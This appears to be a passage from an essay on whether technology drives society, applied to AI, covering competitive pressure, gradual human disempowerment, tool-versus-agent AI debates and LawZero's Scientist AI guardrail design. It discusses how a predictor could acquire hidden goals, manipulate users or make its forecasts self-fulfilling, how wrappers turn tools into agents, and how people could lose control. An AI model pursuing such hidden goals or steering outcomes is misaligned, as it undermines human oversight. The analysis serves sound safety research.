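Critics also complain that no evidence could count against substantivism. Feenberg notes that its defenders can easily dismiss a counterexample as trivial or as a cultural lag that further progress will remove. He says that Japanese and Americans may disagree about sushi and hamburgers for generations, but that if this is their only remaining difference, it no longer matters.

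The original texts give this complaint some support. Heidegger answers the objection that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape by saying that it is there only for tour groups that the vacation industry has sent to inspect it. Ellul says that someone who gives up a method that has worked very well must have found it less efficient from another point of view. With enough points of view, he could describe any choice as a choice for efficiency.

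*Confronting the Technological Society*, an essay in The New Atlantis, calls it "unjust and superficial" to dismiss Ellul as a doomsayer, and reads his apparent pessimism alongside his other writings and his religious commitments. On this reading, Ellul was asking whether people can really deliberate about the future when the process seems rigged in favor of technical advance. That is a good question even for someone who doesn't believe that technique is autonomous. But this reading turns his boldest claims into warnings, which are harder to refute mainly because they assert less.

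Winner's version is better because it could be shown to be wrong. He says that people still steer technology, though their relation to it is not what they expect. He invites readers to send him a list of technological changes that were truly voluntary, and promises to "respond with a list in agreement". He insists only that some important kinds of change cannot be understood as anyone's choice. He also grants that markets shape which inventions appear, and that disasters like the Kaiser's are fairly rare and usually preventable. If a hospital could easily drop its diagnostic software, and its doctors still had the goals they had before using it, that would be evidence against his view.

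This modest version suits AI better because it could be true of credit scoring but false of radiology. It also needs evidence that Winner mostly doesn't supply. He picked examples that fit, and the events of one afternoon in 1914 can't show how many other armies stopped in time.

He is also rather vague about why people go along with technological drift. He attributes it partly to a real process in the world and partly to people's readiness to let it continue, but that readiness can have different causes. A bank manager may keep using a credit score she once disliked because she has come to think of a good borrower as one with a high score, which would be reverse adaptation. Or she may dislike the score as much as ever but fear that the bank across the street will undercut her if she drops it, the sort of competitive pressure that the political scientist Allan Dafoe emphasizes. In both cases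 she keeps the score while the other bank is open, but if it closed, only the manager who feared being undercut would have a reason to drop it.

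## Views on which competition or politics shapes technology

The bank manager fears being undercut by competitors but has not adopted the machine's values, though Ellul and Winner might expect that. Allan Dafoe explains how such competition can force an outcome that few people would have chosen. Feenberg describes a case in which users changed a technology's purpose.

### Selection among rivals

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Dafoe observes that scholars mostly use the term "technological determinism" dismissively. He thinks the view deserves a better hearing, and he supplies a mechanism it had lacked, which he calls military-economic adaptationism. Ellul thought that efficient methods win because modern people accept no other standard, whereas Dafoe's mechanism does not require people to agree on any standard.

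Groups differ in their technology and organization, and those whose arrangements make them richer or better at fighting tend to grow, while the others copy them or shrink. Suppose nine out of ten lenders prefer to interview every applicant, while the tenth uses a score and can lend slightly more cheaply. Borrowers move to the tenth, and after some years the other nine have switched or shrunk, although anyone who surveyed the lenders at the start would have predicted the opposite. Competition made this outcome nearly inevitable, even though everyone involved made a choice at each step.

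Dafoe treats this as a special case of a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism, in which technologies survive because something in their surroundings favors them. That could be war or profit, but it could also be buyers' tastes or engineers' opinions. In the latter cases, the theory is close to milder forms of constructivism, the view that social groups determine what a technology becomes.

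He therefore thinks determinists and constructivists can both be right under different conditions, most prominently different scales of analysis. A historian who studies one factory for five years will find quarrels and accidents, while one who studies a continent over two centuries will find factories nearly everywhere. The mechanism also needs competition strong enough that a group suffers badly for falling behind. A public library can keep its card catalog for decades because no rival library is about to replace it. The pressure eases if rivals can bind one another to the same rule.

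### Meiji Japan

In 1853 an American naval squadron demanded that Japan open its ports. The Meiji government, which took power in 1868, imported Western weapons, railways and factories. According to Feenberg, it was at first firmly instrumentalist and expected Western means to serve Eastern goals, an idea known as *wakon yosai*. But the technology soon seemed to be undermining the values it was supposed to serve. Feenberg counts this in favor of determinism, though he notes that people still dispute how distinctive Japan has remained.

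Dafoe's mechanism seems to fit the details better than either reading. Many of the new rulers were samurai, members of the hereditary warrior class, and within a decade they had abolished most of their own class's privileges. Conscription opened the army to commoners in 1873, and a decree of 1876 stopped most samurai from wearing swords in public. Steam engines don't require such reforms, but a state that expects to face European armies needs a mass army, and it will struggle to pay for one while also supporting hereditary warriors. The rulers gave up privileges they valued to keep their independence, which they valued more.

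The timing also supports this view. Dutch traders at Nagasaki had been bringing in Western goods and knowledge for two centuries, and Japanese scholars had studied them, but no comparable upheaval came until the gunboats arrived. The evidence is imperfect, because the old government had restricted what came in, and railways were a recent invention anyway.

Competition did not dictate how each country responded, however. In *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, Haym and Motin (2025) ask why Japan, which defeated China in 1895, managed to modernize its state while Qing China failed. Threatened states are expected to build up their strength, but Haym and Motin point out that not all are equally able to adopt practices that work elsewhere. Their explanation gives weight to what elites believe. Someone in 1870 would have needed to know a good deal about China's officials to predict whether it would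 reform, but not to predict whether the strongest army in East Asia would soon have modern rifles.

The theory fits both countries a little too easily. If adapting and failing to adapt both count as evidence for it, its supporters have to say beforehand which arrangement is superior. Wars settle that question, but it is much harder to tell which of two hospitals has the superior way of using diagnostic software, because a hospital may grow just because it is better at billing.

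Some historians reject even this limited determinism. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, borrows the military historian Alex Roland's image that technology opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it. They choose when they invent something and again when they adopt it. Each person does have these choices, but Dafoe would presumably reply that those who decline a technology still have to deal with those who adopt it. Japan had largely gone without Western industrial technology until people who had adopted it arrived with cannon.

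### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, asks what competition would do once AI can replace most human work. People influence governments and economies on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also without trying, because these systems can't run without human labor and thought. A government that needs soldiers, clerks and taxpayers has to keep them alive and reasonably willing, and clerks can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to miss because nobody has seen a society without it.

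AI weakens institutions' need for people. A ministry or firm replaces people because the machine is cheaper or because its rivals have already switched, and no AI has to seek power for this to happen. As institutions depend less on people, votes and purchases also lose some of their force. Losses in one area then spread to others. For instance, firms that no longer need workers may use their wealth to influence the state, while AI-made culture changes what voters ask for. The predicted result is that people permanently lose their influence, possibly without any single event that looks like a takeover.

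*Position* (2026), which argues for taxing the use of AI, compares this future with oil states, where governments have less reason to look after their citizens because revenue comes from oil rather than from citizens' work. *Position* says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is badly wrong about the last two. The comparison works better without that claim. Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent heavily on their citizens while allowing them little say in government, which suggests that people might lose the power to insist on an income well before they lose the income. *Position* calls for passing the tax before governments lose their incentive to do so. Norway gives some support for acting early, because it was already a democracy when it found oil and it stayed one.

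The drift could begin while people are still officially doing the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If those teams produce work that no longer reflects human values but win because they are faster, a growing share of important work will stop reflecting those values too. Every team would still include a person, so even an arrangement in which AI seemed only to advise could contribute to the drift.

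### Who exactly would lose power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts much of this for most people but doubts that everyone would lose power. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, governments can tax them. The likely result is that a small group of people becomes extremely powerful. For that group to lose control too, the essay argues, AI would almost have to be misaligned, meaning it pursues something other than what its owners want. The essay's rough guess is that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Only a few states and companies lead the field, they deal with each other repeatedly, and they could ask truthful AI advisers where things were heading.

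Defenders of the paper reply that legal ownership may give very little control. British officials have collected customs duties in the monarch's name since the Middle Ages. Medieval kings had a large say in these taxes and could spend the money, but the present king has almost no say in either. A company's shareholders could end up in the same position, and their property would in any case depend on a state that no longer needed them.

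Critics of the example of the kings quickly pointed out that English monarchs knew they were losing power. Charles I fought a war over it and was beheaded, and James II lost his throne. The example supports the claim that formal and real authority can separate, but it is poor evidence that they separate quietly.

Jedlička makes a similar complaint about the whole scenario, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out strikes, bans and organized opposition. People also act on what they expect, as when depositors ruin a sound bank because they believe it is failing, so a political crisis over AI might come before the AI that people fear. This is a fair criticism of any scenario in which people lose power smoothly. But opposition tends to work because the opponents can withhold something, such as labor an employer needs, and the scenario is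 about people having less to withhold.

Defenders have also reduced the argument to a small model. Two teams, each made up of people and AI, compete for a week, and only the more powerful team survives. Team A asks its AI for as much power as possible. Team B asks for the same on condition that its people stay in charge. Team A wins, and its people are no longer in charge. The model removes nearly everything except Dafoe's mechanism, which makes two assumptions clear: the condition makes team B much less powerful, and the less powerful team cannot survive. Armies at war can come close to meeting these assumptions, but two banks on the same street usually don't, since the less profitable one may stay in business for decades.

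The two sides also want different things. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* holds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a very good outcome, and compares human decision-making in that future to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Owners in that future keep their wealth and may get the results they want, but they no longer make the decisions. Someone who hopes to reassure people that AI will remain a tool can't use this objection, because the paper accepts that AI would stop being a mere tool and doesn't count that as a loss.

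### Technical codes

Dafoe's mechanism assumes that one arrangement is better at something, whereas Feenberg's work is largely about how people settle what "better" means. In *From Information to Communication*, Feenberg uses the early bicycle, an example from the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. Young sportsmen liked a high front wheel for its speed, but people who wanted to get to the shops thought it was dangerous and preferred two low wheels. The low-wheeled design won, and by the 1890s manufacturers built bicycles to a specification that put the seat well behind a small front wheel.

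Feenberg calls such a specification a technical code. It defines an object in purely technical terms, but those terms fit a social meaning that one group gave the object. Once the argument over the design ends, people forget it happened, and the winning design looks like the only sensible way to build a bicycle.

Something similar could happen to AI. If developers come to define a better system as one that finishes longer tasks without help, a system that stops to ask its user will look inferior. A hospital might want a system that stops to ask, but it would then have to argue against the field's shared definition of "good", which is harder than asking for a different model.

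### Minitel

France began testing a national information network called Teletel in 1981, after a report commissioned by its president urged the state to lead the country into the computer age. The telephone company gave away the terminals, called Minitels, officially to provide an electronic phone directory, and the planners expected households to use them to look things up. The company delivered the first 4,000 that year and more than five million over the next ten years.

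Newspaper publishers feared for their advertising and independence, and fought state control of the services. After the Socialists won the 1981 election, the new government limited the telephone company to running the directory and let anyone with a publisher's license connect a computer to the network. In 1986 it dropped the license requirement. IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel* explains that a user typed a code, which might be printed in a magazine or on the side of a bus, and the public network then connected the terminal to the computer offering that service.

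The subscribers used the directory but showed little interest in the other information. In 1982 hackers turned the technical support facility of a service called Grétel into a way for users to message each other. Its operators resisted feebly, though Feenberg suspects the resistance was feigned, then adopted messaging and made a fortune. Many of the imitators specialized in sex. In the summer of 1985 so many people were switching between messaging services that the national data network crashed, cutting off banks and government agencies. In 1986 students used a newspaper's messaging service to coordinate a national strike. By 1987 messaging took up 40% of the hours of domestic traffic, though only a minority of subscribers used it.

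Other countries had the same technology, so it can't explain this. Britain's Prestel started three years earlier, but outside companies could not at first connect their own computers, and users had to buy an expensive decoder for their televisions. It had 76,000 subscribers after five years. Feenberg concludes that users changed what the French network was for, and small firms then wrote new software and interfaces for the new purpose.

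It was an unusually easy victory, though. The operators earned more when people chatted, so users never had to make them do something unprofitable. The telephone company was also a monopoly that could give away millions of terminals without a rival undercutting it, so Dafoe's mechanism was weak inside France. It was stronger outside, and the web eventually displaced Minitel, which France closed in 2012. But people on the web also wanted to talk to each other, so the use that French users had found for Minitel continued after it closed.

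### What an equivalent would take for AI

Jedlička writes that a handful of large technology companies, backed by banks, research organizations and government agencies, control leading AI research. Their customers constantly find new uses for the models, much as Minitel's did, but different parties run the services. Minitel's network, Teletel, carried messages to computers that other people owned. An outside firm that builds on a company's AI model usually sends each request back to that company. The company's model writes the reply, and the company can retrain or withdraw that model.

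A closer equivalent would need models that outsiders can run and alter on their own machines, which some developers publish. Such models would give users some control over design without determining how they use it. A clinic could build a system that shows its evidence and waits for the doctor to decide, while another firm could use the same model to build an agent that acts without human approval.

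Users would also need either companies that gain from the change or a government able to insist on it. Teletel was open because publishers and an elected government had restricted the telephone company before the hackers arrived. So a similar change in AI probably has to begin with a dispute about who may offer what, while the technical code is still unsettled.

Even then, many of the people AI affects are not its users. The French subscribers had keyboards, but OQ, a woman whom a German lender turned down because of her SCHUFA score, had nothing to hack and no subscription to cancel. The customers were the banks, which were satisfied enough with the product. OQ influenced the design through a court.

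### Where the accounts disagree

Dafoe and Feenberg can agree about most of this history and still expect different things from AI, because they differ over how strong competitive pressure is in a given field. A tax office won't lose taxpayers to a rival if it is slow. If it hands its decisions to an AI system, its managers can't plausibly blame competition, and Feenberg would expect citizens' objections to have some effect. A small lender has much less choice. It may lose customers every month that it pays people to read applications, and its promise to keep doing so wouldn't restrain other lenders.

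Kulveit and colleagues would worry about the tax office too. It has to listen to citizens partly because the state needs their work and cooperation, and that need could shrink even if no other tax office competes with it. Feenberg's hope depends on the people affected having something that the designers, or the politicians who control them, want, such as votes, fees or, in the French case, hours of chatting. How much of this bargaining power they keep will vary by field, and a lender's rejected applicants start with very little.

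## Proposals to build AI that predicts and advises but does not act

Feenberg expected people to argue over what a technology is for while its design is still open. Some researchers have tried to settle part of that argument for AI in advance by proposing systems that predict what would happen and tell people, but leave the acting to them. The idea is older than today's language models, and its first defenders and critics disagreed mostly about what might happen inside such a machine before it answers.

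### Calculate, then display

In 2011 the Singularity Institute, a small research group, was warning that a machine much smarter than people could destroy them unless its makers gave it the right goals. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the group and discussed the warning by phone and email with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who took it seriously (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky didn't see why a computer that could calculate the results of different actions couldn't simply report them.

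His example was Google Maps, which has no goal that deceiving people would serve. A driver enters a destination, the program scores possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver can ask for another if they dislike it.

Karnofsky sketched a far more capable version in a few lines of code. The program turns the user's request into a way of scoring outcomes, predicts and scores the outcome of each possible action, and reports the highest-scoring action with predictions the user can explore. In a 2012 essay he reduced the idea to two steps. An agent calculates which action would best achieve some aim and then executes it, whereas a tool does the same calculation and then displays the result. He thought programmers could separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all existing software, so they could always choose to display the result instead.

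Tallinn replied that somebody could turn the tool into an agent with a trivial "master" program, which would repeatedly query the tool for the best action and carry it out. His example was a program that keeps querying the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably be easy, but he doubted that a sensible owner would do it. He had written that connecting Google Maps to the car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", a remark weakened by the driverless taxis that companies now run. Karnofsky worried more that the owner could use even a perfectly obedient tool to take over the world.

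They also disagreed about how people would build such a system. Karnofsky expected that people would first have to understand general intelligence well enough to write it down, since most useful superhuman programs so far had been closer to "written by humans" than to self-taught. Programmers who write the prediction step themselves know what is in it, but today's language models learn that step from data. Tallinn had said that the prediction step was the part of the sketch that concerned him, and in hindsight he was right to pick it out, because deleting the command to execute doesn't remove any goal that training has put there.

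### Searching for plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky in 2012. He granted that a machine that only plans and reports might turn out to be the best option, but he thought the proposal sounded safe mainly because it was stated in English rather than mathematics. He argued that no program can try every possible action, so it needs shortcuts, and its suggestions will depend partly on what those shortcuts make easy to find. Its suggestions also need explaining. When a chess program recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of positions. If a machine recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can tell by reading the sequence whether the protein will fold as predicted.

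Programmers could require plans that people understand, but the program would then have to account for the user's reaction, which creates a new problem. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells her that she will soon die of it whatever she does. She despairs and ends her life, as the program predicted, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

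The example is contrived, and it doesn't quite fit Karnofsky's sketch. His program scores plans by what would happen if somebody carried them out, so making a bad plan sound attractive wouldn't raise its score. It would in the example, where the machine scores messages by what happens after somebody reads them. Developers move toward that kind of machine whenever they reward a chatbot for answers that people like, so Yudkowsky's worry applies better to later systems than to the one he was criticizing.

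The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished oracles, which answer questions, from genies, which carry out commands, and sovereigns, which have an open-ended mandate to act. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he argued that oracles and tools could be dangerous too. A powerful search returns whatever plan scores best, and if the user's criterion left something out, that plan may be terrible. He described an experiment in which researchers used an automated search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The winning circuit was instead a radio receiver, which met the criterion by using the tracks on its own board as an antenna and amplifying signals from nearby computers.

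Bostrom also worried about what such a search might do while still running, for instance if getting more computers would help it with a hard problem. Tallinn had proposed a similar test, in which anyone designing an oracle should explain what it would do if asked a famous unsolved question in mathematics, and what would keep that computation from having harmful side effects.

People can't check everything a capable machine tells them, but checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, a laboratory can make a protein the machine has designed and see whether it folds. Advice is much harder to check when people can test it only by following it, as with advice on how to respond to a threatened invasion. They would have to trust the machine to be honest, and neither Karnofsky's sketch nor Yudkowsky's reply explains how to make it so.

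### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler objected that most people imagined advanced AI as a single mind pursuing a goal, an idea that came from an idealized model of human decision-makers. He proposed that people could instead get the same range of abilities from many AI services, each with a bounded task. *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, introduces his proposal with the example of Google Translate, which would still be a translation program even if it translated better than any human.

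Upstart's loan models are already bounded in this way, but a system made of bounded services may not be bounded itself. A firm could build Tallinn's master program from individually harmless services by connecting one that drafts plans, one that scores them and one that sends emails.

### Scientist AI

LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's research organization, has worked out the most detailed proposal of this kind. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) start from the possibility that worried Tallinn, that the part of the system that predicts could itself have goals. They call this implicit agency and trace it to training a model to imitate people and then rewarding it for answers that people approve of. Earlier work on oracles tried to confine a superintelligence that had already been built. Bengio and his colleagues want to train a system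 so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* proposes a design centered on the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In one example, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030, and the Predictor returns 0.05. A language model also calculates probabilities, but for each possible next word. If most people who write about a subject are wrong, a good model of their writing will be wrong in the same way.

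### Recording who said what

A language model's training text mixes measurements with advertisements, jokes and lies, and the model learns to continue all of it. For Scientist AI, developers would first convert each piece of text into a true record. They would record direct measurements, proven theorems and the actual output of programs as facts. They would record nearly everything else as a "communication act", which states that a particular source said something at a particular time and place.

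The Flat Earth Society, for example, claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. This would be recorded as the fact that the claim appeared in the society's FAQ in 2025, which is true whether or not the claim is. A greeting such as "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, would be recorded as the fact that somebody said hello.

When a record contains a claim, training would make the system consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation of why somebody made it. Bengio and colleagues expect such underlying facts to provide most of the explanation. If a drug works, that one fact can explain thousands of statements by patients, doctors and journals in several languages. The system should then learn to distinguish what is true from what people would say.

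This is an assumption, as the paper acknowledges, and researchers could test it by asking a trained system both questions about the same claim. The assumption looks weakest where many people share an error. For centuries European doctors wrote that bloodletting helped their patients, and medical custom explains those records about as well as the treatment actually working would. From such records alone, the system should be uncertain whether bloodletting helped, and it would need other evidence, such as death rates, to settle the question.

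### Weighing the evidence

The Predictor is meant to estimate a Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement given all the evidence. Suppose a company announces that its new compound lowers blood pressure, as 200 out of every 1,000 similar compounds do. Companies make such announcements for 90% of the compounds that work and 60% of those that don't. An independent trial then reports success, which happens for 80% of the compounds that work and 10% of those that don't.

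| | All compounds | Company says it works | Trial also reports success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Works** | 200 | 180 | 144 |
| **Doesn't work** | 800 | 480 | 48 |
| **Share that works** | 20% | 27% | 75% |

The trial matters a great deal, but the announcement hardly matters because companies tend to make one either way. A model that had only learned to imitate writing about the compound might well have repeated the company's confident claims.

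Scientist AI would have to do something similar for every explanation of its whole dataset that anyone could express in words, mathematics or code, with a starting preference for shorter explanations. No computer can do this exactly, so a neural network, the Predictor, would learn to estimate the answer. Another component, the Explainer, would propose intermediate statements that bear on the answer, as a mathematician might sketch a proof before judging a conjecture. The Predictor would assign probabilities to these statements, and the system would average over several sets of them. People could also read the statements, which would give them more to check than a probability alone.

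Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor honest, though it can still be wrong. They use the word narrowly, to mean that its answers depend on the evidence, the starting assumptions and the available computing power, and never on the effects those answers would have.

### Training that ignores the effects of predictions

A predictor can also make its predictions accurate by changing the world. In LawZero's example, a Brazil player who wants to forecast a World Cup match correctly could predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. Tallinn suspected something similar in 2011, writing that an oracle might have the implicit goal of making its answers true.

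The proposed remedy is a rule called consequence-invariance. Developers fix the dataset before training starts and score the Predictor only on how closely it matches the posterior for that dataset. They may not reward it for anything that happens after people use its answers, or use such results to choose between saved versions of it. If two versions fit the data equally well, but a hospital tries both and finds that patients do better with one, developers may not prefer that version for that reason. Doing so repeatedly would select predictors for their effects on people. Developers can still include the hospital's results in a later dataset as ordinary facts.

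The Predictor can still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, because forecasting an effect is different from being rewarded for it. The paper also gives the rule a mathematical form. If two futures are equally likely given the past, such as two that differ only in how some coin tosses come out, then swapping them must also swap an invariant predictor's answers, so it can't favor either future.

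In one example, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the forecasts influence each step. A predictor that treats left and right alike can't steer the marker from both sides toward a chosen point on the right. It could still steer the marker toward the middle, which is its own mirror image. The paper says the formal rule is hard to test from outside, and its exact relation to the plain rule about rewards still needs study.

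A developer may find the rule against selecting predictors by their effects easier to follow in its training code than in its business. A company that keeps the versions customers pay for and drops the others is still selecting by effects, only more slowly than a training program would. Bengio and colleagues want to exclude this kind of selection too, but ordinary competition selects products this way.

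### The scaffold and the guardrail

The Predictor only returns numbers. A scaffold of ordinary code decides which questions to ask it and which answers to release. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold runs a check called the guardrail, in which the Predictor estimates the chance of a harm the designers have specified, both if the answer is released and if it isn't. If releasing the answer would raise the risk too much, the user gets no prediction.

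LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that telling the user this would lead to serious harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer. The guardrail compares odds rather than subtracting percentages, so a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand counts for far more than a rise from 50% to 51%.

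The design treats not answering as the safe choice. That is sensible when a stranger asks about toxins, but a doctor treating a poisoned patient may need the same facts within minutes. Bengio and colleagues say that cases in which not answering carries risks need a separate analysis. They also leave it to people to define harm, and concede that a definition able to withstand heavy optimization would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They think the guardrail can work with a less perfect definition.

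The scaffold may have to choose between self-fulfilling forecasts. If a trusted system warns that a bank will fail, the warning could start a run that makes the bank fail, but a forecast that the bank is sound could also come true. Accuracy therefore can't determine which forecast to release, so the paper allows the scaffold to choose the one with less predicted harm, as long as it follows explicit criteria that people have audited.

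A system that makes that choice, as most people would want, is selecting its output to bring about an outcome. So is a system that withholds the toxin answer. The Predictor may be non-agentic while the product around it has a modest goal, which its designers have stated openly. That goal is very different from the hidden goals that worry LawZero, but the product is still not quite a tool like Google Maps.

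### What the safety proof establishes

A real Predictor would never match the posterior perfectly, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous one. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the risk of the specified harm above a limit the designers set.

Their proof compares Predictors with roughly equal training scores. Imagine all the networks that developers might start with before training, sorted into bands according to how far their answers are from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share. The theorem says that at every point in training

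chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If at most one Predictor in a billion were dangerous in each band, and training could multiply that share by at most a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. These figures are illustrative, and nobody can calculate the real ones directly.

If C exists, the proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the case depends on the reasons for thinking that C and R are small. For R, the paper points out that large harms usually require many mistakes that fit together. In its example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to pass 10,000 harmful replies, 100 to each of 100 healthy users, for the chatbot to gradually do them severe damage. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about one Predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000.

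The paper calls this a rough heuristic, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because a network's mistakes tend to be correlated. A Predictor that underestimated the harm done by flattery would repeat the error across many conversations, so one false belief could produce all 10,000 mistakes. Bengio and colleagues reply that such systematic errors should be rare, because they would conflict with other evidence and training would penalize the conflict. This is plausible for flattery, which people have written about a great deal, but less convincing for a new kind of harm with little evidence in the data.

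The argument that C is small relies on consequence-invariance. Since nothing in training rewards the harm or anything that leads to it, training could favor dangerous Predictors only by accident. Researchers could try to refute this by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would cast serious doubt on the claim, but a search that found none wouldn't prove it.

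The theorem also defines danger by the posterior rather than by the truth. If the dataset contains no sign that a chemical is poisonous, a Predictor could match the posterior exactly, count as safe and still help to poison a town. Even with a perfect Predictor, answers that are each acceptable could add up to a serious risk, so the paper has to assume that the guardrail would keep the total risk over a series of answers within the limit.

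### What the paper leaves open

Nobody has yet written the algorithm that would mark the sources. The paper specifies what the marking must achieve but not how to do it, and many cases will be hard to classify. For example, a table of temperatures on a website might be a set of measurements or only somebody's claim to have made them. The paper proposes treating doubtful cases as claims, which is cautious but leaves the system with fewer firm facts to learn from.

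The safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse. An owner with bad intentions could remove the guardrail or choose a definition of harm that leaves out what he plans to do, so Karnofsky's worry about the person who controls the tool still applies. The argument also leaves out honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, datasets chosen to steer the results, and what might happen when several Predictors interact.

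Another problem is knowledge that the network has but can't express in words. The Explainer is meant to make the system's reasoning visible, because the system uses the Explainer's proposed statements to produce its answer. Bengio and colleagues accept that this only partly solves the problem. They argue that a process hidden in the network would still have to cause many coordinated errors to do serious damage, so their response to this risk also depends on the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare.

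People can make the Predictor part of an agent, as the paper's abstract states, and this is the most important point for the idea of a tool. A scaffold could use the Predictor just as Tallinn's master program would. LawZero doesn't regard this as an abuse, and its statement accompanying the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes agentic extensions as the direction of its current research.

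### Cost, timing and competition

The paper considers the objection that a system without goals would lose out to others because useful AI has to run experiments, look things up, use software and adapt. The independent writer Gwern Branwen has long argued that agents will displace tools for reasons like these. Tallinn similarly argued in 2011 that groups with rival systems would want to cut the time their machines spent waiting for a person. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure existed but thought it hardly mattered, because the first reckless owner of such a system would probably win anyway.

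Bengio and colleagues answer that the part that acts can be separate from the part that has to stay honest. People or the software around the Predictor can search databases and run programs, and the Predictor can use the results as further evidence once a person or program has labeled their sources. A trained component could even choose which program to run, as long as developers judge its choices by whether they improve the estimate, not by their effects in the world. They rule out training the Predictor itself on the results of its own actions. This is a significant limitation, because reinforcement learning of this kind is one of the main ways developers make agents better at long tasks.

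This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a system without goals couldn't do anything useful. It is a much weaker reply to the objection about competition, because the system competing with agents would itself be an agent with a non-agentic part inside. Its goals might be easier to inspect, but it would no longer leave the acting to people.

Cost is another difficulty. The paper argues that marking sources adds information without removing any, so the same data, computing power and kind of network could in principle support the same abilities as a language model, but it doesn't test this. Developers would still have to mark an enormous dataset and train a new system from scratch, and the Predictor would have to evaluate many intermediate statements for each careful answer. The paper suggests fine-tuning an existing model as a source of evidence. This would be cheaper, but the result would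 not be Scientist AI as specified.

LawZero is also starting late and small. It began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 article in the Canadian magazine Be Giant. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate Scientist AI's main components at scale. The July paper is entirely theoretical, and the November article reports no test results, only a plan to demonstrate the first working products in 2027. By then any potential customer for Scientist AI will probably be using other companies' agents, and may see little reason to switch unless laws restrict the most autonomous systems, as the physicist Anthony Aguirre has proposed.

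The first product may avoid this contest. Be Giant reports that Scientist AI will begin as a guardrail for other companies' systems, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high. The guardrail would only have to judge the agents' work rather than do it, and a firm that has lost data through an agent's mistake has an obvious reason to buy it. But it must recognize harm in the plans of agents that may be more capable than it is, and do so fast enough that customers leave it switched on.

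As a guardrail for AI agents, Scientist AI would not be a mere tool, even if its design worked perfectly. Nobody would review each estimate before the system blocked or allowed an action, so the Predictor would in effect make the decision, much like SCHUFA's credit score. People would still set the threshold for acceptable risk, but a firm that loses sales whenever the guardrail stops one of its agents could raise it.

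## The argument that agents will displace tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen makes two arguments that agents will displace tools. The economic argument is that people will choose agents because agents do more of what people want done. A firm that loosens a guardrail because it keeps losing sales is responding to a specific form of this pressure. The argument about intelligence is that a system that can act will also become better at predicting and advising. Branwen says people make the economic argument more often, but thinks the one about intelligence matters more.

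### People want results

Advice is useful only once someone acts on it, so a system that also acts saves its user a step. Branwen points out that few people want driving directions for their own sake; they want to reach their destination without driving. Likewise, an investor wants the money rather than excellent advice on which stock to hold for a few microseconds.

Human review matters more as the AI gets faster. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less because the other parts eventually take nearly all the time. Suppose an analyst needs 60 minutes to write up a loan application and a colleague needs 10 minutes to review it. If an AI system cuts the writing to 0.6 minutes, the review takes 10 of the remaining 10.6 minutes.

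| | Writing | Review | Total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People only** | 60 min | 10 min | 70 min | |
| **AI with review** | 0.6 min | 10 min | 10.6 min | 6.6-fold |
| **AI without review** | 0.6 min | none | 0.6 min | 117-fold |

If the lender keeps the review, even an AI that wrote instantly would make the process only seven times as fast. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the computing cost of a given piece of AI work to fall by a factor of at least four each year. They note that any tasks that still need people would become bottlenecks, which raises the pressure to automate those too.

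But the table measures how long one application takes, and many firms can wait ten minutes. They can hire more reviewers, each of whom now gets through far more applications than before, so review adds to their wage bill without limiting how many applications they can process. Hiring doesn't help a high-frequency trading firm, because extra staff don't make any single check faster. In 2012 faulty software cost the American trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour. Branwen finds this unsurprising, since no profitable firm in that business could keep many people in the loop.

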